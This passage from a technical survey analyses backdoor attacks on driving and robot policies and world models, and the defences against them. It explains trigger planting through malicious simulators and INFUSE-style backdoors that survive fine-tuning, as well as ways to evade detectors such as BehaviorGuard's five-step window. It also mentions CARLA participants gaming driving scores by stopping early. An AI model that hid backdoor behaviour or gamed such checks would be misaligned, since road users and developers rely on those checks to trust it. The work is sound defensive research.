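Vyas and colleagues reasoned that a policy may react unusually to a trigger even if the trigger looks ordinary. They tested this in a small grid world, not in Breakout, so they did not try their detector on the missing tile. The policy had to walk to a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross, formed when three extra lava squares lined up with the main strip of lava. When the cross appeared, the backdoored policy walked into the lava. Without the trigger, it succeeded in about 95% of episodes, as did a clean policy.

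The detector records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and finds each neuron's normal range, for example between its 2nd and 98th percentiles. While the policy runs, it counts how often neurons leave their ranges and flags the episode if the count passes a limit. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and falsely flagged 3% of those without one.

Setting the ranges requires no triggered examples, but Vyas and colleagues used triggered episodes to choose the best of 720 combinations (nine sets of ranges with 80 limits each). A defender who has never encountered the trigger would have to guess which combination to use, and would probably do worse. The method also needs access to the network's internal values, and it only raises an alarm. For a car, Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human when the alarm goes off.

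### BehaviorGuard: replacing unusual actions

BehaviorGuard examines only the policy's actions, so it doesn't matter what the trigger looks like. In most of its tests, the policy assigns a probability to each of a few possible actions. The defender records these probabilities in clean runs and calculates the average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each action $k$. At each step $t$, it measures how many standard deviations the probability $p_{t,k}$ of each action lies from its average, $z_{t,k} = (p_{t,k} - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$. The drift score is half the sum of the squares:

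$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{t,1}^2 + z_{t,2}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of actions. In practice, BehaviorGuard adds a tiny constant to each $\sigma_k$ to prevent division by zero. Suppose a simple driving policy has three actions:

| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate | Drift score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | |
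| Ordinary moment | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Sudden braking | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 42.5 |

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores in clean runs, so 5% of clean steps exceed it. To avoid reacting to brief fluctuations, BehaviorGuard intervenes only when the last five steps are all above the threshold. While that holds, there is a 50% chance at each step that it replaces the policy's action with a reference action. The reference action is the most common action at the same step number in the clean runs, regardless of the current situation.

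Yu and colleagues compared BehaviorGuard with projection and with BIRD and SHINE, which try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. The table gives average scores in three Atari games, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Defence | Breakout | Space Invaders | Seaquest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 445 / 33 | 722 / 114 | 1,663 / 141 |
| Projection | 212 / 221 | 282 / 429 | 902 / 825 |
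| BIRD | 478 / 404 | 626 / 653 | 1,684 / 1,631 |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 880 / 952 | not reported |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 775 / 783 | 1,673 / 1,656 |

BehaviorGuard restored the policy's scores when the trigger was present without lowering them when it was absent. Some of its scores are higher than the undefended policy's scores in normal play, but scores in Breakout and Space Invaders vary by more than 100 points between episodes, so these gains may mean little. BehaviorGuard added about 18% to the running time, whereas projection made the policy more than five times slower.

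It is surprising that reference actions chosen by step number work at all. Atari games start from much the same position each time, so an action that was right at step 300 of earlier games may often be right again, but traffic doesn't repeat itself in this way.

The most relevant results for driving come from two-player contests between simulated bodies, such as sumo wrestling. The trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent, similar to a trigger made of two overtaking cars. In three contests, the trigger reduced the policy's win rate from 33–50% to 16–19%, and BehaviorGuard restored it to its normal level. A policy's actions naturally vary with what its opponent does, so the drift score alone wasn't enough, and Yu and colleagues added a measure of how abruptly the distribution of drift scores changes. Without this measure, the win rate in sumo recovered only to 26%, compared with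 37% for the full method.

### How well the detectors separate clean from triggered behaviour

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more triggers but also raises more false alarms. A detection curve plots the share of triggers caught against the share of clean cases wrongly flagged, across thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random triggered case scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. BehaviorGuard's AUC was above 0.90 in all the Atari games, but Yu and colleagues plotted no curves for other defences.

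*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores each step using the states and actions so far. It fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to 20,000 clean episodes. The model's uncertainty is the alarm score, and it is high for combinations of state and action unlike those in the clean episodes. To score a step before the episode has finished, PolicyGuard uses the endings of recorded clean episodes in place of the missing future steps.

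| Detector | AUC, patch in three Atari games | AUC, opponent's moves in four contests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | 0.90 | not tested |
| PolicyCleanse | not tested | 0.72 |
| SHINE | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.86 | 0.86 |

STRIP, which was designed for image classifiers, did best on patches but needs the policy's action probabilities. SHINE needs the complete episode, so its result would come too late for a car. PolicyGuard needs neither, so it could work on a sealed driving unit. When Guo and Huang wrote the backdoor as a separate program that takes over when the trigger appears, PolicyGuard's AUC was 0.87, while STRIP's dropped to 0.48.

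An AUC of 0.86 is still far too low for road use. Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard caught 75 to 80% of the triggered steps and raised a false alarm on about 10% of the clean ones. A car that makes ten decisions a second would average about one false alarm per second of ordinary driving. PolicyGuard doesn't intervene, so Guo and Huang didn't have to decide what the policy should do after an alarm.

### Why checking the rewards isn't enough

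Attackers often plant a backdoor by rewarding the policy for the harmful action, so some defences look for unusual rewards. The malicious simulator built by Rathbun and colleagues neither reads nor changes rewards. If the policy doesn't take the harmful action when the trigger appears during training, the simulator carries out random actions for the next few steps. The policy then does badly and is penalised by the developer's own, correct reward function, so a developer who inspected every reward would find no error in the calculation. In the intersection task, the trigger made the simulated robot accelerate 92% of the time, yet the policy's reward without the trigger was only 5% below that of a policy with no backdoor.

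An attacker can weaken defences that depend on rewards just by keeping its changes to the rewards small. When Yu and colleagues tested such an attack, BIRD recovered 64% of the lost performance and SHINE 72%. BehaviorGuard, which ignores rewards, recovered all of it.

A malicious simulator can also spoil the clean runs that projection, activation ranges and drift scores depend on. When Uddin and colleagues contaminated 10% of the states used to estimate the subspace, recovery from BadRL in the harder test fell from 99.9% to zero, because the subspace of normal states then included the trigger. Developers should therefore record their clean runs with a real car, even if they trained the policy in simulation.

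### What other sensors do to a visual trigger

An attacker who places a sticker on the road controls part of the camera image but not the readings of the other sensors. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers using a camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. They trained the robot with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and used a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the robot performed the attacker's chosen movement after the patch appeared in its camera image.

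| Attack | Success, PPO | Success, TRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SleeperNets, fixed patch | 21% | 12% |
| TrojDRL, fixed patch | 35% | 44% |
| BadRL, fixed patch | 57% | 47% |
| New attack, varied patches | 84% | 76% |

These fixed-patch attacks are far more reliable in simulated games. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop on the robot to its LiDAR readings, which differ each time it meets the patch, so the policy never receives quite the same triggered input twice. That is plausible, but they didn't test a camera-only robot, and changes in lighting and viewing angle could account for some of the drop. When they stopped varying the patch's size, angle and brightness during training, the success rate of their own attack on PPO fell to 57%.

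Extra sensors therefore make a simple trigger less reliable, but they don't protect against an attacker who trains with many versions of it. A poisoned policy can also ignore the extra sensors. In one demonstration, the robot drove straight into an obstacle although nobody had tampered with its LiDAR. The study tested no defences.

### What changes on the road

None of the papers that introduced these defences tested them on driving. Bharti and colleagues mention a car only as an illustration. The closest experiments to driving used wheeled robots, in studies by Rathbun and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, but both studies tested attacks. The rest of this section is therefore inferred from how the defences work.

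BehaviorGuard's formula needs a list of separate actions, but driving policies usually choose a steering angle and an acceleration from a continuous range. Yu and colleagues describe their two-player contests as continuous but also leave continuous actions to future work. A developer could instead measure how far the steering angle is from its average, but normal steering at a roundabout would look extreme compared with an average over all roads. The baseline would have to describe normal steering for each bend and speed, which requires a second model of good driving. The reference action has the same problem, since no single action is right at the 300th step of every drive.

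Mistaking a genuine emergency stop for an attack is also a bigger problem on the road than in a game. BehaviorGuard gives the sudden braking in the example a score of 42.5 whether a trigger or a child caused it. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes nearly two seconds. If the policy makes ten decisions a second, BehaviorGuard would start to intervene after half a second and replace about half of the remaining braking commands with "hold speed".

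Projection can hide an emergency from the policy. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard, so that the state in the two-speed example becomes (2, −4). The projection changes it to (−1, −1), in which both cars are travelling at the same speed and there is no reason to brake. A real state would contain more numbers, such as the distance between the cars, but the method keeps the directions in which clean states vary most, and rare emergencies add little to that variation. An autoencoder trained on ordinary drives could fail in the same way. Staging emergencies during the clean runs would help, but it would also widen the range of states treated as normal, which leaves more room for triggers.

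Waiting for five unusual steps does little harm in Breakout, but a car can leave its lane in that time. If a trigger makes the car accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², the car moves half a metre sideways in half a second and reaches a sideways speed of 2 m/s. If it started less than a metre from the edge of its lane, it will cross the line within about another 0.2 seconds. An attacker could also avoid the defence by making the policy misbehave for four steps, behave normally for one, and repeat. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who adapt to the drift score.

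Such a defence could be made safer by letting it override steering and acceleration but never release the brakes. A backdoor could then still trigger an emergency stop on a motorway. To prevent this, the car would need a separate check, outside the learned policy, of whether LiDAR or radar detects anything to stop for. Such a check could also have stopped the TurtleBot before it hit the obstacle. It would have to be very reliable before anyone let it cancel braking, because LiDAR and radar can miss hazards that a camera sees.

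## Repairing a poisoned policy or world model

A monitor or an input filter leaves the backdoor in the policy, so it has to catch the trigger every time. A developer who can change the weights may prefer to remove the backdoor once, before the car goes on the road. Usually the developer doesn't know the trigger and has only clean drives. The simplest repairs are to continue training on those drives or to delete parts of the network that look suspicious. Other methods search for the trigger first.

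### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further on new data. The hope is that the policy will lose the backdoor while it practises ordinary driving. A simplified policy shows why it may not. Suppose that a single neuron, $h$, responds to the trigger and changes the steering angle:

$$\pi^{+}(s) = \pi(s) + v\,h(s), \qquad h(s) = \max(0,\; w \cdot s - b)$$

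The weights $w$ and $b$ keep $h(s)$ at zero in every clean scene, and $v$ sets how hard the car swerves when the trigger appears. If $y$ is the human driver's steering angle and training minimises the squared error, the gradient for $v$ is

$$2\left(\pi^{+}(s) - y\right) h(s)$$

This is zero in every clean scene. The gradients for $w$ and $b$ are also zero, because small changes to them leave $h(s)$ at zero. Training on clean drives would therefore leave the swerve unchanged, however many drives were used. Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually remove the backdoor, along with the policy's response to anything else missing from the clean drives.

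In a real network, the same weights handle the trigger and ordinary driving, so fine-tuning can disrupt a backdoor by accident. This would explain why the results of fine-tuning vary so much. For example, fine-tuning on clean images almost eliminated a football-triggered backdoor in a driving model, but further training did not remove the BadVLA backdoor from a robot's model.

Pruning deletes neurons instead of relying on training to change them. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, then fine-tunes the rest. It would delete $h$ immediately, but it would also delete a neuron that detects level-crossing barriers if the clean drives contained no barriers. An attacker can also evade it by spreading the backdoor over neurons that are active in ordinary scenes. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) disturbs the neurons in the way that most increases the error on clean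 data, then deletes those it disturbed most. The idea is that disturbing a backdoor's neurons can activate the backdoor without the trigger.

### A backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning barely changes

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how INFUSE, one of the two attacks in TrustVLA's tests, survives fine-tuning. The researchers first fine-tuned clean vision-language-action models on several robot tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the part that reads the arm's own position. The researchers then froze the parts that had changed more and trained only the stable ones on a mixture of normal and poisoned demonstrations. In the poisoned demonstrations, a blue mug accompanied a malicious action.

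The table shows what remained of the backdoor after a simulated customer fine-tuned OpenVLA on clean data. The figures are averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks. An unpoisoned model succeeded 96% of the time without the trigger.

| Where the attacker put the backdoor | Success, no trigger | Success, trigger present | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts that fine-tuning barely changes (INFUSE) | 95% | 3% | 95.3% |
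| All parts | 92% | 53% | 42.2% |
| Parts that fine-tuning changes most | 85% | 83% | 10.8% |

Attack success here follows the same relative formula as in *BadVLA*, so INFUSE's 79.8% on a real arm measures a drop from a low baseline. An unpoisoned model succeeded at the arm's three tasks only 29% of the time. The poisoned model succeeded 28% of the time without the mug and about 5% with the mug in view, so the backdoor clearly survived.

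BadVLA's attack success rate fell to 31.7% after the same fine-tuning, although its original tests had suggested that further training wouldn't stop it. Fine-tuning can therefore work against one attack and fail against another on the same model, and a developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether fine-tuning will work.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that defenders look for parts of a model that stay unusually static during fine-tuning. This check seems unlikely to expose INFUSE, because the attack is designed to use parts that also stay static in clean models. Resetting up to 20% of the model's modules, as in weight auditing, still left attack success at 90.4%.

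A developer who adapts a downloaded model to driving might well freeze its image-processing part to save money, which would preserve the part that INFUSE poisons. A new action head would probably not reproduce a robot arm's malicious movement, because it has to learn waypoints from scratch. But an attacker would not face that obstacle after releasing a poisoned driving model that other companies then tuned to their own cars.

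### What repair does to a poisoned world model

Training the stable parts harder might remove such a backdoor but reduce ordinary performance. Riaño, Abad and colleagues measured this loss for world models in *When the World Lies* (2026). Their attack makes the world model convert any image with the trigger into one fixed internal state, from which its predictions make the attacker's action look best. A controller that plans with those predictions, or trains on them, then selects the attacker's action, even though the controller's developer used only clean data.

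The first test used Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, and a planner that searches over possible actions at every step. The trigger was a red patch in the image. In the table below, alignment is the cosine similarity between the planner's action and the attacker's, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The last column is the share of triggered steps with an alignment above 0.8.

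| Repair | Clean success | Triggered success | Alignment | Closely aligned steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 0.95 | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 0.40 | 39% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of neurons | 82% | 7% | 0.39 | 39% |
| ANP, 10% | 80% | 3% | 0.89 | 86% |
| ANP, 20% | 77% | 5% | 0.69 | 62% |
| ANP, 80% | 32% | 16% | 0.07 | 23% |
| Attention distillation | 67% | 5% | 0.22 | 27% |

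Attention distillation briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. Fine-tuning partly reduced the robot arm's alignment with the attacker's goal, but the arm still failed on 92% of triggered runs because it no longer followed the attacker consistently but did not return to its task either. Deleting 80% of the neurons nearly eliminated the alignment but also ruined the arm's performance on ordinary tasks.

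Part of the remaining failure comes from the red patch itself, not the backdoor. The same patch cut a clean Reacher model's success from 81% to 52%, so even a perfect repair might restore only about 52% with the patch in view. Fine-tuning reached 8%, and the patch's effect on a clean model doesn't account for the remaining gap of 44 percentage points.

In the second test, which used a simulated two-legged walker, the developer repairs the world model and then trains a new policy on its predictions. Without any repair, the walker earned a reward of 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation left the alignment at 1.00 and the triggered reward at 42 or less. Deleting 20% of the neurons with ANP lowered the alignment to 0.12, but the walker still earned only 22 with the trigger, compared with 920 without it.

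Riaño and colleagues then raised the learning rate for fine-tuning, which makes each training step larger. For comparison, they fine-tuned a clean world model in the same way. Each cell shows the walker's reward without the trigger, then with it.

| Learning rate | Poisoned model, fine-tuned | Clean model, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
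| 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |

At the highest rate, the trigger no longer had an effect, but the walker lost about a third of its ordinary reward. This one successful repair looks fragile and may be partly due to luck. The same training ruined the clean model, and with less clean data, the repaired walker earned a reward of only 52 without the trigger.

A developer would also need a reason to attempt such a damaging repair. Standard checks of prediction quality would not provide one for three of the four poisoned world models, which fell within the normal range of clean models on every check.

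### Why detecting the trigger doesn't restore control

The researchers also tried STRIP, which looks for the trigger while the controller runs. It blends each incoming image with each of eight clean images. In a clean scene, the planned action changes from blend to blend, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same action. STRIP perfectly separated images with the red patch from clean ones (AUC 1.00). With a faint noise pattern as the trigger, the AUC fell to 0.72. Applying the same test to the world model's internal state instead of the action raised the AUC back to 1.00 and took less computation. But when the attacker trained the model to treat blended triggers as clean, the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, and the trigger still took control in 96% of triggered episodes.

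Even a perfect alarm would not give the planner a good action. The planner must choose an action at every step using only the world model's internal state, which the trigger has replaced with a fixed state chosen by the attacker. The alarm indicates that this state is wrong but not what the right state would be, and replanning from the same state would produce the same action. Comparing the model's prediction with the next camera image could also expose the problem, but only after the controller has taken the first bad action.

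Erasing the patch before the image reaches the world model, as TrustVLA does, might recover the right state. The study didn't test this, and erasing a patch would not help against another of the study's triggers, a blue tint over the whole image.

The alternative is a separate backup controller, which TrustVLA's fail-safe would also need on the road. On Reacher, the hijacking stopped as soon as the patch disappeared, and the arm then completed its task. A backup would therefore be needed only while the trigger was in view. A car might pass a sticker on a wall in a few seconds, but it might follow a lorry with one on the back for many kilometres.

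### A driving world model that makes a rider vanish

*BadDreamer* attacks VaViM, a driving world model that predicts the next few frames of the front camera's video. A separate module, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of that future. The attacker poisons ordinary nuScenes clips by pasting an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into the first four frames and leaving the next four unchanged, so the rider disappears halfway through. Every frame that VaViM learns to predict is therefore a genuine recording, and VaVAM trains only on clean drives.

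The researchers counted a path as unsafe if the car kept going where it should have yielded. The first column below is the share of tests in which the road user was missing from all four predicted frames.

| Model and road user | Missing from prediction | Unsafe path | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% of clips poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
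| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, blue-clothed rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

In clean scenes, the poisoned model's planned paths were slightly closer to the human driver's than the clean model's were. All of these results are open-loop, so they show that the car planned to drive toward the rider but not how often it would have hit one.

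The researchers take the last two rows as evidence that the backdoor responds to one particular rider. That is broadly right, but a backdoor is not very well hidden if the model plans an unsafe path in about 30% of tests with a blue-clothed rider. They give no figure for the clean model with blue-clothed riders. If it did about as well with them as with yellow-clothed riders, the backdoor roughly doubled the failures, and a developer who tested the planner on many different delivery riders would have a good chance of noticing.

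*BadDreamer* reports no test of a defence. Fine-tuning might work better against this trigger than it did against the red patch, because ordinary recordings contain things that resemble it. In a city where a delivery company dresses its riders in yellow, clean video would include many who stay in view as they approach. Each of those clips would directly contradict the backdoor, so the gradient would no longer be zero. A developer could also film such riders deliberately, but would first have to guess that riders were the problem.

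The backdoor also causes the world model to predict that the rider will disappear, but the rider is still there in the next camera image. A car could check for road users that its world model expected to disappear. One late action matters less for a car that first detects the rider 50 metres away than for a controller that must react immediately. The car would still need another way to plan its path after the check failed.

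### Searching for the trigger first

If a developer can find the trigger, or another input that causes the same behaviour, they can train the policy on scenes that contain it. In the simplified policy, $h(s)$ is nonzero in those scenes, which provides the missing training signal, so training can correct the swerve.

In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers in contests between two simulated bodies, where a sequence of movements by one makes the other fall over or lose. They trained a new opponent whose reward was the negative of the suspect policy's. The opponent moved for 10 to 40 steps and then stood still for 50, because the damage took time to show. They counted the movements as a trigger if the suspect fell or its reward dropped abnormally. These movements sometimes looked quite different from the attacker's but caused similar failures.

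The researchers repaired the policy by replacing its actions in the recorded failures with ones that earned more reward, then retraining it by imitation on a mixture of the corrected recordings and normal contests. In their tests, three random starting positions were enough to identify every backdoored policy, and the repaired policies won more often than policies fine-tuned with an earlier method. The search usually took over two hours per policy, and the repair took about two more.

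Opponents' movements are only one kind of trigger. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which Yu and colleagues compared with BehaviorGuard, is designed to work when the type of attack is unknown. It treats reconstructing the trigger as an optimisation problem. Like PolicyCleanse, it needs access to the weights.

### Plan2Cleanse: searching and replanning

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, adapted the search to policies that nobody can retrain. The defender needs a simulator and has to be able to run the policy in it, but doesn't need the policy's weights or any clean data. The search looks for the sequence of opponent's actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that does the suspect policy the most harm:

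$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_T} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} (-r_t)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the suspect policy's reward at step $t$. Plan2Cleanse builds a tree of possible sequences of opponent actions instead of training an opponent. At each point in the tree, it tries an action in the simulator and records how badly the suspect policy does afterwards. It chooses the next action sometimes at random and sometimes close to the most harmful one so far, so the search gradually concentrates on promising branches.

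The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes, starting from 500 random situations. In the races, two bodies run toward opposite finish lines. In the mobile network, a malicious device sends signals that make the policy disrupt other users' connections.

| Test | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid race | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
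| Ant race | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Mobile network, backdoor that rarely responds | 1.5% | 12% | 74% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in policies without a backdoor. The ant race is weaker evidence than the other two tests, because trying random movements found a trigger nearly as often as PolicyCleanse did. A trigger is not very hard to find if the backdoor reacts to so many movements.

Once it has a list of triggers, Plan2Cleanse monitors the opponent during real contests. If the opponent's action is close to a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates several hundred short futures, each starting with a slightly altered version of the policy's own action. It then takes the first action of the future that earns the most reward. When the opponent's action isn't close to a known trigger, the policy acts as usual.

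In the humanoid race with the trigger present, Plan2Cleanse raised the win rate from 35% to 53%, while PolicyCleanse reached 40%. A policy without a backdoor won only 47%, so some of Plan2Cleanse's improvement probably comes from looking ahead in a simulator, which would help a clean policy too. In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse won 31% of contests and PolicyCleanse won 40%.

For Atari games, the search blanks one square of the screen at a time to find the one that changes the policy's action. The scores below are listed first without the trigger, then with it. Each game of Pong ended after one point, so scores range from −1 to 1.

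| Defence | Pong | Breakout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 / 0.03 | 22.9 / 16.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.87 / −0.04 | 8.2 / 6.5 |
| BIRD | 0.96 / 0.96 | 19.9 / 19.9 |
| Projection | 0.97 / 0.97 | 21.5 / 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 1.00 / 0.95 | 22.9 / 20.5 |

Neural Cleanse, designed for image classifiers, reconstructs a small trigger pattern and trains the network to ignore it. Plan2Cleanse did not reduce trigger-free scores in these games, because it never replanned without a trigger. BIRD lowered the ordinary Breakout score by 13%, although it caused no loss in Yu and colleagues' tests. The published scores for BIRD and for projection are identical with and without the trigger, including their margins of error, so they may not come from separate tests.

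Although the defense didn't reduce performance in other settings when no trigger was present, it may do so in contests between moving bodies, because an opponent's normal movement can come close to a known trigger and start the replanning unnecessarily. The main results don't include win rates for the defended humanoid or ant against an opponent that never uses the trigger.

### What a driving version would need

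A search in simulation could find the trigger only if the simulator contained it. A search over other cars' movements could discover two cars overtaking at once, but only if it controlled both. It would never find a sticker or a yellow delivery rider, because neither is a movement. To find those, the search would have to add objects and vary their appearance and position, and the simulator would have to render them realistically enough for the policy to react as it would on a road. Chen, Chin and colleagues argue that a moderately inaccurate simulator is good enough, since replanning looks only a few steps ahead. That is reasonable for choosing a safer action, but it doesn't help if the simulator lacked the trigger when the search ran.

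Each addition makes the search larger. If two cars can each brake, hold their speed, accelerate, or change lane to either side, there are 25 combinations at every step and almost 10 million sequences of five steps. Tree search handles this many sequences by following partial successes, such as an opponent's movement that makes the humanoid stumble before it falls. The near-miss drives in the two-car attack teach the policy to drive normally when only one car passes, so a search that tried one car at a time would have no partial success to follow. Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating the search from different random starting points.

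In traffic, a low reward is also a less reliable sign of a backdoor. A search for the most harmful behaviour by other cars will quickly find ramming, which would hurt any policy. The developer would need to check whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash, for example by running a trusted planner in the same situation. But a developer with such a planner might prefer to use it to drive the car, unless it was too slow or too cautious for everyday use.

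Speed is also an obstacle to replanning on the road. Each replanned action in the humanoid race took about 2,000 simulated steps. At 100 camera images a second, rendering those steps would take 20 seconds. The mobile network needed only about 50 steps and 26 milliseconds, but its simulator had no images to render. A car has fewer controls than a humanoid, so it might need fewer simulations, and a planner that works from a list of objects could skip the rendering.

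A learned world model can predict the results of many actions without a full simulator, but it would also have to come from a source the attacker couldn't reach. If the car replanned with *BadDreamer*'s world model, the rider would be missing from the simulated futures as well, and driving straight ahead would get the highest score.

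## Testing whether a defence harms ordinary driving

Every defence changes the training data, the weights, the camera image or the final action, and any of these changes can make a car drive worse when nobody is attacking it. Measuring that harm requires a closed-loop test, in which the car's mistakes affect what happens next, and more test runs than most studies of defences report.

### The eight results an experiment needs

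A complete experiment tests a clean policy and a poisoned one, each with and without the defence. The tester runs all four versions on the same routes, with and without the trigger, which gives eight results for each defence. The table below compares two defences, using invented figures for the number of routes completed out of 100. The trigger is two cars overtaking at the same moment, which would be difficult for any driver.

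| Policy | Defence | No trigger | Trigger present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 96 | 78 |
| Clean | A | 74 | 70 |
| Clean | B | 21 | 20 |
| Poisoned | None | 95 | 10 |
| Poisoned | A | 88 | 72 |
| Poisoned | B | 20 | 19 |

Defence B makes the car fail nearly everywhere, yet it would look like the best option in a study that reported only attack success. Some studies of robot arms define attack success as the relative drop in task success when the trigger appears. By that definition, attack success is 89% for the undefended policy, 18% with defence A and 5% with defence B.

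Fu and colleagues encountered this when they tried fine-pruning on a robot model poisoned with INFUSE. On one group of tasks, the pruned model failed all 500 runs without the trigger and all 500 with it, so its attack success rate under their formula would be zero. They left pruning out of their main comparison, partly because it had destroyed the robot's ordinary ability.

The defended car's losses with the trigger present need to be compared with the clean policy's. With Defence A, the car still loses 16 routes when the trigger appears, but a clean, undefended car loses 18 to the same manoeuvre, so the backdoor may not be causing any of the remaining losses.

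With Defence A, the poisoned policy completes 7 fewer routes and the clean policy completes 22 fewer. A gap like this can occur in practice. In the tests on a simulated walker, the strongest fine-tuning left the poisoned world model with about two thirds of its ordinary reward but ruined a clean one. A developer usually doesn't know whether a policy is poisoned, and a good score without the trigger doesn't show that it's clean, since poisoning improved some of these scores in the graffiti attack. Most policies probably aren't poisoned, so the drop of 22 routes is the better guide to how much the defence will harm ordinary driving.

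### Why open-loop error misses the damage

An open-loop test is easy to run, but it only compares planned paths with recorded ones and can miss serious damage. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave blank camera images to a version of VAD that also receives the car's own speed and movement. Its object-detection score fell from 45.5 to 0, but its average path error on nuScenes rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres.

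Blanking the cameras would block every sticker or balloon used as a trigger, and it would increase path error by 9 centimetres. CADET's masking increased it by 7 centimetres. Guo and colleagues concluded that path error can't show what a planner relies on.

Li and colleagues added a measure of how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road. Blank images raised that rate from 2.5% to 3.7%, so the measure is more sensitive than path error. But setting the planner's speed input to zero lowered the rate to 1.2%, because a car that plans to stay still doesn't cross the edge. A defence that made the car stop too often could therefore look like an improvement by this measure.

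Path error is also a poor predictor of which planner drives better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven planners and found no reliable relation between path error and closed-loop performance.

### The closed-loop driving score

Many closed-loop tests use the CARLA simulator and give each route a driving score:

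$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

$R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty for each one. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. In *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a driving agent called Transfuser finished its route but hit two vehicles, so it scored $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 36$.

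Multiplying the penalties can reward a car for giving up. Suppose a car hits another vehicle a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along its route. If it finishes, it scores $100 \times 0.6^3 = 21.6$. If it stops just before the halfway point, it has hit only one vehicle and scores $50 \times 0.6 = 30$. According to CARLA, participants in its public ranking had worked this out and were ending their runs early. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* applied a penalty for every infraction in this way. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalties add up inside a fraction instead:

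$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is the weight of each type of infraction. With an assumed weight of 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, the car would score 32 for finishing and 29 for stopping early.

The older rule could overrate any defence that stops the car after an alarm, because stopping partway through the route raises the score if the poisoned policy drives badly enough. Testers can avoid this by reporting route completion and infractions separately.

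### Current benchmarks

Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation. Its driving score still multiplies the penalties for infractions. A single run of 220 routes is too small to detect minor harm reliably. If a policy completes about 70% of the routes and the routes are independent, two runs can differ by almost 9 percentage points by chance. If a defence made the car fail on another 5% of the routes, a tester could easily miss it without repeating every route several times.

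*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) reports further problems with the benchmark. On a ten-route version, a car that ignored its sensors, drove at 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point on the route scored 48.6, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD, two well-known planners. The benchmark's standard controller often replaces a planner's steering with a gentler angle towards the route. With this turned off, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed.

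In a backdoor test, a controller that replaces sharp steering could also suppress the attacker's swerve, and a tester might then wrongly credit the defence. The benchmark's comfort score is also a poor check on side effects. Across eight planners, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still, so a defence that kept stopping the car would seem to make the ride more comfortable.

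NAVSIM tests a planner on real recordings. The planner makes one plan, and the benchmark simulates it for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop evaluation with better metrics, because the planner never responds to the results of its plan. The second version of NAVSIM adds artificial follow-up scenes that depend on the first plan.

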